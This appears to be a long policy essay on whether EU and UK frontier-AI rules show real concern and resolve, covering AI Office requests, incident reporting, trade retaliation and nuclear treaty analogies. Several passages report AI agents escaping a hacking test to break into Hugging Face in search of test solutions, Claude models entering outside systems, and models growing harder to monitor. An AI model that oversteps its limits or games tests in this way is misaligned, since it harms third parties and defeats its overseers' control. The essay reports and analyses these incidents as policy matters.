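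The letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes. According to Euractiv, a company risks a fine for not answering only after the Commission sends a second request. The AI Office had therefore begun with about the mildest formal step available. A Commission with little interest in catastrophic risk might have done the same, since it had just acquired the power to do so and AI incidents had been in the news all summer.

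The AI Office's questions are better evidence of what worries it. Virkkunen said the office wanted to know how developers prevent people, or AI, from stealing a model, which suggests that its concerns go beyond consumer protection. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. On 9 October she added that the office was asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

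In Rhein-Zeitung's report, Virkkunen said that warnings from within the industry that AI might wipe out humanity could be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its system very dangerous should not release it. She thought the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and that biological weapons could become a danger later. Her concern seems sincere, though more measured than some developers'.

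In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that the agents were looking for the test's solutions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

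On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that it had asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had corrected their practices (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

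Uuk also summarises an open letter from several civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, for instance of how much computing power they have used, and called for the EU to develop ways of checking them. Neither Uuk's newsletter of 24 November nor Mätzler's article of 2 December reports the Commission evaluating a model or fining a developer under the Act.

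### What the companies answered

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that all the companies had replied to the August safety requests and that the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November. The answers are not public. The Commission says its rules have already forced providers to hand over information, but a spokesman declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any company revealed something it would rather have kept secret.

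Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August, so European law had some influence even before the Commission could punish companies for breaking it.

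OpenAI did not report every incident involving its agents. In September, independent security researchers wrote that the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not submitted a formal incident report about RubyGems. OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

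The AI Act requires providers to report "serious" incidents but leaves it unclear how severe an incident has to be. OpenAI reported the break-in at Hugging Face, which seems to have been the worst of the three. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly. Or it may not have known about every incident early enough to report it. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

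OpenAI might also have argued that it had no duty to report any of this. Constantin cites lawyers who think the Act's research exemption covers testing, and four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, have complained that current rules do not apply to the testing phase. But a Commission spokesman quoted in The New Indian Express says the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

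This uncertainty affects what observers can infer from the reports. If a company reports an incident only because the law plainly requires it, observers learn little beyond its willingness to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic notified the Commission when they had at least an arguable case for staying silent, which suggests that they valued good relations with it. But both companies were about to publish the news anyway, so telling the Commission a little earlier had almost no downside for them. No court has yet had to decide whether the Commission could have made them do it. A better test of the EU's influence would be whether a company reports an incident it wants to keep private, and OpenAI filed no report in the RubyGems case.

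### Whether EU law caused the changes

The clearest change since the requests is a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster, which OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026. In the same post it disclosed further cases of "misalignment", its term for models taking unexpected actions. OpenAI had received the AI Office's questions about three weeks earlier, so the EU may have prompted the change, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

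However, several other events in those weeks could have led OpenAI to act, and it may have been working on the framework before any of them. Early in September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, which also counts as European influence. On 11 September the security researchers published their account of the RubyGems incident. Over the following weekend the leaders of several frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to do more about safety after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination. Current and former employees were also publicly voicing fears about uncontrolled AI.

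California's law is another possible cause. A company that has to report critical incidents to one government needs a procedure for finding them and deciding which ones qualify, and it can use the same procedure for another government with little extra work. OpenAI could therefore have built its framework for California and then used it in Brussels, or the reverse. American authorities can also apply pressure through investigations, and Virkkunen said in November that several states were investigating the incidents.

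The Commission published the Code in July 2025, after the developers had published their own safety policies. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These documents describe which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and much of the Code's safety chapter covers the same subjects. The Code cannot have caused the first versions of these policies, but the companies may have been anticipating regulation, since European legislators were already negotiating duties for general-purpose models in 2023. However, other governments were also discussing rules, and Anthropic had presented itself as safety-minded from the start.

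Customer demand is the hardest rival cause to separate from EU law. Crum argues that AI companies cannot create enough trust in their products on their own, so they may benefit from regulation that gives customers reason to trust those products. A bank in Singapore might ask a developer for the kind of safety report required by the Code because the bank finds it useful. This would be a Brussels effect through the market, since the bank would be relying on a European standard. But if the bank would have asked for something similar anyway, the EU has contributed only the format.

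Comparing companies can help a little. If signatories adopted a measure from the Code after July 2025 and Meta did not, the Code would be a plausible cause. But Meta is also subject to the AI Act, so the comparison could detect an effect of the Code but miss an effect of the Act. It would also rest on one large American company that refused to sign and differs from the signatories in many other ways. Comparing what one developer offers in different markets avoids the differences between companies, but it would detect only measures confined to Europe. If a developer gives Americans and Europeans the same safeguard, there could be a strong Brussels effect or none.

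The most reliable evidence is conduct that only European law would explain. OpenAI had no other obvious reason to notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, and companies would not have answered the EU's detailed questions about the security of their models if it could not restrict their access to its market. On this evidence, the Act has already changed what foreign developers tell a European regulator, but nobody has yet produced comparable evidence that it has changed how they train models or whether they release them.

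The Act could also be keeping developers from weakening their safety practices. A developer can relax its own safety policy whenever competition makes the policy a disadvantage, but it cannot drop a legal duty so easily. If the EU's rules now require only what careful companies already do, they may seem to have no effect until one of those companies wants to stop. To detect the effect, an observer would then need to know what the company would have done without the law, which even the company may not know.

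Foreign governments interested in the EU's resolve would learn most from a case in which the AI Office demanded something that a developer had refused to do voluntarily. The November questions could lead to one, because OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose from a full account of how their models escaped than from a general description of their security. If the AI Office finds the answers inadequate, it will have to decide whether to evaluate the models or fine the companies, and other governments will be able to see what it does.

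## What the EU and UK have paid or conceded for their rules

If the AI Office fined an American developer, European exporters might lose more in tariffs than the developer paid. In the earlier worked example, such retaliation counted as much as a loss in the AI race if the government expected it and the rule caused it. Many of the losses that people attribute to European AI rules fail the second condition, because they come from privacy, competition or content laws that the EU would probably have passed even without any concern about AI catastrophe.

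### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have kept several well-known AI products from Europeans for months.

| Product | US release | EU release | Law behind the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition, according to Apple |
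| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Unclear |

The Irish privacy regulator, which supervises many American technology companies for the EU, held up Google's and Meta's releases. It said Google had not given it enough information, and it asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their products to rivals.

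The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after all four products had arrived. Developers might have delayed releases in anticipation, but OpenAI also at first withheld Sora from British users, even though the UK had no comparable law. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold some new models from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its complaint was about training on European data, and it still planned to release the models in the UK, where the data protection law is nearly the same.

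The launch dates are reliable, but the explanations for delays come from companies with something to gain. Apple was in dispute with the Commission over the DMA and would have been happy for its customers to blame the law. A product can also arrive late because it doesn't yet work well in German or the company lacks computing power.

The frontier duties have shown little sign of delaying major models since they took effect in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States at the same time, five days after the duties began. Europeans did lose access to two of the most capable models in June 2026, but a US government order caused this.

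The earlier delays are a real drawback of European regulation, but they are almost no evidence of European concern about frontier AI. A government with no interest in catastrophic risk could have had the same privacy and competition laws, and so accepted the same delays.

### The companies that hoped to reach the frontier

The 2023 campaign against legal duties on AI models is better evidence, because it targeted the frontier rules themselves and Europeans expected those rules to hurt them economically. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Renault and Heineken, signed an open letter warning that the European Parliament's draft would harm Europe's competitiveness. One of the letter's organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it.

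In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding duties on foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate applications of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France and Germany each had a young company to protect that was training its own models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating applications instead of models.

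The three governments got about half of what they wanted. The deal of December 2023 kept binding duties on models but limited the heaviest to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's largest model had reached. This gave Mistral a little more time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

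The direct cost for such a company seems modest. Suppose it needs thirty extra people for testing, security and reports, at €200,000 each (both figures are invented). That comes to €6 million a year, or about 0.35% of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025. A delay could easily cost more than the salaries. If a new model would bring in €20 million a month and the extra work made it three months late, the company would lose €60 million, and perhaps customers who did not want to wait.

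The Parliament and the other member states held out for duties on models against the French and German proposal, which is some evidence of concern. An unconcerned EU could have accepted the proposal to protect Mistral, kept consumer protection through the rules on applications, and given up nothing in the race. But some associations of small European software companies also wanted duties on the big developers, because otherwise the compliance work would fall on the firms that build products on the developers' models. A legislator who cared only about those firms might have voted the same way.

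The campaign is evidence that the EU would race if it could, though a rival who read only the final text of the Act would miss it. The governments of the EU's two largest economies fought to protect their companies' chances, and within days of the deal President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

### American threats, and the laws behind them

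Most of the American pressure since 2025 has been about other digital laws.

| Date | What Washington did | European measure at issue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lobbied the Commission against the draft Code of Practice | AI Act |
| August 2025 | Threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes and platform laws |
| December 2025 | Threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies | Platform laws, taxes and fines |
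| December 2025 | Barred a former commissioner and four campaigners from the US | Digital Services Act |
| July 2026 | Announced a trade investigation and promised a tariff | DMA fine on Google |
| November 2026 | Proposed a 15% tariff | Manufacturing overcapacity |

None of the EU fines that angered Washington came under the AI Act. MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025) lists 2025 fines of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta, €120 million for the social network X and €2.95 billion for Google. Another Google fine in July 2026 brings the total to €4.66 billion.

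In that last case the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day, 24 July, Trump wrote that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*. He announced an investigation under Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets the US impose tariffs over practices it finds discriminatory. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that he also promised a substantial tariff and said the penalties on American technology companies would be "entirely reversed".

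By late November, the tariff Trump had proposed for the EU was based on excess manufacturing capacity. The US Trade Representative found on 25 November that policies in the EU and thirteen other economies had led to such excess, and National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* traces these findings to investigations that began in March, before the Google fine. The proposed 15% rate is also the ceiling the EU accepted in its July 2025 trade deal with Trump at Turnberry, as Frankl (2026) points out in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*. It would be wrong to attribute the proposed tariff to the EU's digital rules, let alone to its AI safety rules.

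Under the proposal, the EU still faces the threat of an alternative 20% rate if Washington decides that consultations or existing commitments are unsatisfactory. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024, so five more percentage points would mean up to €27 billion a year in extra duties, before exemptions and any fall in trade. American buyers would pay some of that. Even so, the extra duties could be more than forty times the €600 million maximum fine on the invented Californian company, so an EU that cared only about commerce would drop the fine if it thought the fine would trigger the higher rate.

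Retaliation against Europe for enforcing a law on app stores could also weaken its position in the AI race. The European companies that the Trade Representative named as possible targets in December 2025 included Mistral, and limits on chip exports would affect every European data centre that trains models.

American retaliation has become somewhat slower. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, so the administration now has to rely on laws such as Section 301. The Section 301 investigations into overcapacity took eight and a half months to reach their findings. A digital investigation that started in late July 2026 and took as long would reach its findings around April 2027.

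Few European legislators could have expected any of this when they voted for the AI Act in 2024, so their vote is poor evidence of resolve. The Google fine is much better evidence, because the Commission had received explicit threats seven months earlier. But the fine of about $1 billion is only roughly 0.25% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, which was about $400 billion, and the DMA allows fines of up to 10%. The Commission may have chosen an amount that it hoped Washington would tolerate. And since the DMA concerns competition, a government with no fear of advanced AI could have imposed the same fine.

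The American lobbying of April 2025 was different because it targeted the Code of Practice itself. The Commission published the Code three months later with its safety chapter in place, which is slight evidence of both resolve and concern. Washington attached no specific penalty to its objection, so the EU did not have to show how much it was prepared to lose.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

In early July 2025 Mistral and more than forty other European companies asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed the amendments that became the AI Omnibus of 2026, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices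 will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

Enforcement of the general-purpose model duties began on schedule, nine days after Trump's threat over the Google fine. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make the Code of Practice general law, but it did not change the 10²⁵ threshold or the maximum fines.

European officials said they had eased the rules to strengthen competitiveness and not because of American pressure, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). They could be expected to say that either way, so their choice of which rules to postpone is better evidence. They gave most of the relief to the many companies, a large number of them European, that use AI in hiring, banking or manufacturing. If they had mainly wanted to placate Washington, the obvious concession would have been to the handful of American companies that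 train frontier models. Technical standards for high-risk AI were also running late, and without a delay companies would have had to comply before knowing exactly what compliance meant.

The EU's changes could be read as keeping the rules it considers most important for preventing catastrophe and relaxing the rest, or as relieving its own businesses and leaving the burden on foreign ones. The unchanged threshold is slight evidence against the second reading, because raising it to 10²⁶ would have freed Mistral from the heaviest duties and still covered the leading American developers. The EU may also have left the threshold alone out of inertia, since reopening that part of the Act would have invited governments and companies to ask for changes.

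The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that the EU is indifferent to catastrophic risk, and better evidence that it will move a legal deadline when enough European companies complain. Foreign developers will have noticed that the EU firmly refused a delay in July and formally proposed one in November.

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's programme, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would come within the following year. The package of October 2026 still put no duty on developers.

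The government's stated reasons for the delay have changed. At first it said that it would consult and wanted to get the bill right. By mid-2025 Kyle favoured a more comprehensive law that would also cover copyright, which was then the subject of a parliamentary fight involving British musicians and film-makers. Anonymous Labour sources gave the Guardian a different explanation in February 2025. They said ministers had planned a short bill that would require companies to submit large models for testing by the AI Security Institute, but had held it back because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The department said it remained committed to legislating. The sources' account fits the UK's decision that month to join the US in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration.

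In December 2025 the US suspended a technology partnership it had signed with the UK in September. News reports connected the suspension with Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards. Like the EU, the UK was under pressure over rules unrelated to frontier safety.

Foreign governments can learn more from a broken promise than from one never made, but what they learn depends on why it was broken. If ministers dropped the bill because they feared American retaliation, foreign governments should lower their estimate of British resolve considerably but their estimate of British concern only slightly, because even a worried government might have decided that the bill wasn't worth the retaliation. If the bill got stuck in the copyright dispute, they should lower both estimates slightly. Britain's continued funding of the AI Security Institute is some evidence that it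 is still concerned, since an unconcerned government would have had no reason to keep funding it, except perhaps to gain influence.

The government lost very little by breaking its manifesto promise, because few British voters choose a party for its policy on frontier models. An American official who wants to know whether a new British promise is serious should look for something that would be more embarrassing for ministers to abandon, such as a published draft bill with a date for its first debate.

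### Leicht's argument that enforcement would give way

Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that serious European enforcement is unrealistic if it burdens developers. A frontier developer that finds a requirement annoying enough can ask the American government for help and use its own economic weight to escape the Code. European governments are choosing carefully which disputes to pursue because they fear retaliation.

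He also argues that a law that uses access to a consumer market to change foreign companies' behavior works best the first time, when mid-level officials can negotiate it and companies get used to it before politicians notice. He thinks the EU's privacy law succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for that, and he expects even a Democratic administration would not encourage Europeans to regulate American AI companies. If he is right about how such laws pass, the AI Act's passage is weaker evidence of resolve than it seems, because its supporters did not have to overcome the opposition that came later.

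Canada is his best supporting case, though he doesn't use it. In June 2025, after American threats, the Canadian government scrapped a digital tax hours before it was due to take effect, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. This shows how quickly a government can retreat, although Canada depends on the American market more than the EU does, and a tax is easier to drop than a safety duty that might prevent a disaster.

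The Commission fined Google even though officials knew what Trump had threatened, which counts against Leicht's argument. Leicht could answer that the fine was small and that Google did not have to change how it develops AI. The AI Office also sent its first requests for information a month after Trump's threat, so American anger did not stop the EU from using its new powers. Leicht could again answer that the EU demanded little, since answering questions is about the least a regulator can ask of a company. He considers the Code's safety chapter a very effective way to implement the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and says that his doubts about the Act as a whole apply least to this part.

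A better reply is that the companies may not ask Washington for help. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies had told the EU it was time to slow down on self-improving models (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026). A company that has said this would look foolish if it then asked the White House to help it avoid a safety test. It might look less foolish if it complained about a fine, or about a demand that its rivals didn't face. Meta, which never signed the Code, may not feel bound by what other companies told the EU.

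Campaigners want to test Leicht's prediction soon. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wrote to the Commission before its powers began, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, so the three-month mark has passed and the six-month mark falls in early February 2027. The letter's signatories argued that the regime's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Even without American pressure, the AI Office's small staff may need more than six months to build a case that survives in court.

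Nothing so far contradicts Leicht's argument, which applies only to enforcement that hurts. The EU has not yet tried any under the AI Act. If the AI Office ordered a developer to restrict a model and kept the order in place after the US imposed a tariff, his central claim would be wrong. A settlement in which the company offered some commitments would be harder to interpret, because either an effective regulator or one afraid of retaliation might accept it.

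### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give foreigners access to them without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to export or re-export either model, or transfer it within a country, to any foreign person. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the order was broader than the ban on foreign customers that early accounts often described.

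Anthropic cut off Americans, which the order did not require, because it could not separate them from foreign users at short notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the method narrow and no more dangerous than what other public models could do. It disagreed with the order but obeyed it.

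Two weeks later the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said in a statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that a licence is no longer required. The order lasted eighteen days, but the AI Office had to wait months to test a Mythos model, so the order cannot explain the whole delay.

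The legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who queries the model never sees its weights or code, and that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to people of many other nationalities, including Canadians and Danes.

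Nothing in these accounts suggests that Washington was punishing the EU for its rules, so the order should not count as retaliation. It did show Europeans what retaliation could look like. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities.

Dependence on AI models weakens the AI Office's strongest measure, which is to take a model off the European market. The more European hospitals and security agencies rely on a model, the more its removal would hurt Europe, and the less reason its developer has to believe that the Commission will remove it. Competition between suppliers reduces this problem. Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed available in June, so most customers could presumably switch to something slightly worse. They could do the same if the EU removed one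 dangerous model, but not if the US government responded by restricting every American developer's models at once, although the American companies would then lose their European revenue too.

The order also exposed a weakness in the Commission's new power to ask for a model's weights. Giving weights to a foreign evaluator is much closer to an ordinary export than letting a foreigner use a chatbot is, and according to the Harvard analysis, access to weights is probably a release of technology. If the AI Office demanded the weights of an American model and the Commerce Department made that subject to a licence, the developer could obey only one of them, and would almost certainly obey the US government because it can imprison the developer's executives.

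The British institute was luckier with its timing. By agreement with Anthropic, it was among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release. But the order, as written, made no exception for British officials, so good relations with Anthropic would not have preserved their access once the US government objected.

European politicians concluded that they needed their own technology. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from the French centrist Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders, who seldom agree. In its milder first public response, the Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Nine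 days before the order, Virkkunen had already spoken in Fortune (2026) of avoiding risky dependence on a single supplier, company or country.

Spending driven by this worry could change how other governments read the AI Act. In November 2026 EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin, and heard from Mistral's Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned that AI could escape human control. Von der Leyen said afterwards that the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven large computing centres and needed at least €500 billion of investment in technological sovereignty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. If that produced a European frontier developer, keeping the Act would put the EU at a real disadvantage in the AI race. For now, a suspicious observer in Beijing or Washington sees the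 EU asking others to slow down while it tries to catch up.

### What American and Chinese officials have said

American officials mostly describe the EU's digital rules as discrimination. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office complained of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives", and a Republican congressman, Scott Fitzgerald, said that the DMA's test is in effect whether a company is large, successful and American. Neither complaint was about the AI Act's safety duties. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, also bases its case on the DMA.

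When American officials do talk about AI, they complain more about regulation's effect on the AI race than about protectionism. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and he objected to foreign governments placing tighter restrictions on American technology companies. According to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*, Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, said in Riga in September 2026 that he wanted the EU to work with the United States on AI. He added that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China.

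Puzder's statement is the most useful of these because it implies that he takes the Act's reach seriously, whatever he thinks of the motives behind it. He would have no reason to set a limit on rules that he thought American companies could ignore. Trump has gone further, calling fears about existential risk from AI a hoax and opposing global rules, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026). European law has evidently not changed his mind. He could reject the Europeans' message and still accept that they believe it, but he has not said what he thinks they believe.

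No senior American official seems to have publicly cited the AI Act as evidence that Europeans sincerely fear catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that none of them sees it that way, because a trade negotiator who admitted that the other side was sincere would make his own demands harder to defend. Officials' private remarks would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely hear them.

Leicht describes a worse possibility, in which European rules make Americans less receptive to AI safety. He says that safety advocates in the United States have to defend themselves against accusations of importing European ideas, and that the label "European-style" doesn't help them. If so, Americans could see the Act as a sign that AI safety is a foreign cause, even if they also see it as a sign that Europeans are serious about it.

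Washington has treated the UK's institute more favourably. The technology partnership of September 2025 provided for the institute to work with its American counterpart, which suggests American officials found its testing useful. But the agreement was suspended three months later, so the institute's good reputation did not protect the UK in other disputes.

Chinese officials have said very little in public about what either set of rules shows about European or British beliefs. China sent a vice-minister to the British AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and signed its declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier models. China may have attended because it shared the concern, or because it did not want to be absent when others discussed the rules. It attended even though the UK had no frontier law then either.

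### The renewed push for a global agreement

According to mitk.am, Virkkunen said in late September 2026 that Washington had openly rejected international regulation because it feared for innovation, but that the EU would keep promoting an agreement. The EU supported a proposal for an international AI safety body, made by Finland and Norway and signed by another twenty countries. Earlier in September, von der Leyen had announced joint work with Canada and the UK on evaluating and verifying models, and said that the AI Act gave Europe standing to lead.

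After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, the EU renewed its push. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen says that working with Congress offers a chance to discuss global governance, though it will take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Voter surveys indicate that worries about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' success. A Democratic Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump can veto the bills, and his administration still runs the Section 301 investigations.

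The EU gives up very little by proposing a treaty, since most of the duties in it would presumably already apply in Europe. Any government that was behind in AI might also want one. The proposal would be stronger evidence of European intentions if it limited the EU's own computing centres or gave foreign inspectors access to them.

European leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. US hearings on the proposed tariffs are due to begin on 25 January, so the leaders may have a better idea by then of what the US government is prepared to do.

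## Earlier cases of rules made by those with little to lose

Long before the AI Act, governments tried to restrict activities carried out mostly by others. States without nuclear weapons have banned them, states that rarely torture anyone have ratified treaties against torture, and the EU has tried to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions. Other governments have had years to respond to these rules, so the three cases give some idea of what foreign governments notice, though they are too few to show how often such rules convince anyone.

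### The treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined

In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its parties promise never to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also promise not to let other states deploy such weapons on their territory and not to help anyone do what the treaty forbids, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to a Stockholm research institute's figures reported in The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*.

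Countries' decisions to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons arguably reveal nothing about them. Almost all the members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and few could have built any. Austria and Costa Rica gave up no military option by joining. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join, arguing that the treaty disregarded the realities of international security. They criticized its likely consequences but did not question its supporters' sincerity.

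South Africa looks like an exception because it once had nuclear weapons, but it dismantled them around 1990, more than 25 years before the treaty existed, so joining added little to what observers already knew. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said at the treaty's first review conference that no other country had developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them (Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026)). The motive for destroying them is open to interpretation, since some historians think the apartheid government did not want to leave the bombs to its successors.

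The treaty's supporters reply that it was meant to change norms by making nuclear weapons as unacceptable as chemical and biological ones, not to demonstrate its members' restraint. Members also present it as a complement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports.

The states that have the weapons have shown little sign of this change so far. China has rapidly enlarged its stockpile, and President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its own. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Membership of the ban treaty is growing slowly. It had 69 parties in November 2023, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), and 73 in February 2025. By the end of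 November 2026 it had 75, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it (UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026)). This doesn't disprove the argument about norms, because norms can take decades to change and arsenals might have grown faster without the treaty.

The other reply is that some members resisted pressure from a powerful ally. In October 2016 the US government urged its NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations, warning that a ban could damage defence cooperation. Four years later, the Associated Press reported that the US had written to states that had ratified the treaty, telling them they had made a strategic error and should withdraw. The Philippines, an American ally, ratified it four months later.

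New Zealand had already lost more over a similar policy. In the 1980s it refused to admit ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, and in 1986 the United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand. New Zealand passed its ban into law the next year and joined the new treaty in 2018. It had no weapons to give up, but it lost some protection, so its policy was good evidence of how much it valued being nuclear-free.

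Most members risked far less, and the pattern of who stayed out suggests that the risk mattered. No NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Neither has Japan, the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, which relies on American ones for its defence. The Japanese probably don't fear nuclear weapons less than people in Austria, which did join. Membership mostly shows whether a state depends on a nuclear-armed protector, just as the lack of a strict AI law may mostly show how much the law would cost.

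The American letters also suggest that Washington thought the treaty mattered. A state without nuclear weapons cannot control a missile in Montana, but it can refuse to host one on its own territory. Similarly, the EU can bar an AI model even if it could not have stopped the model's training.

### Whether treaties screen states or constrain them

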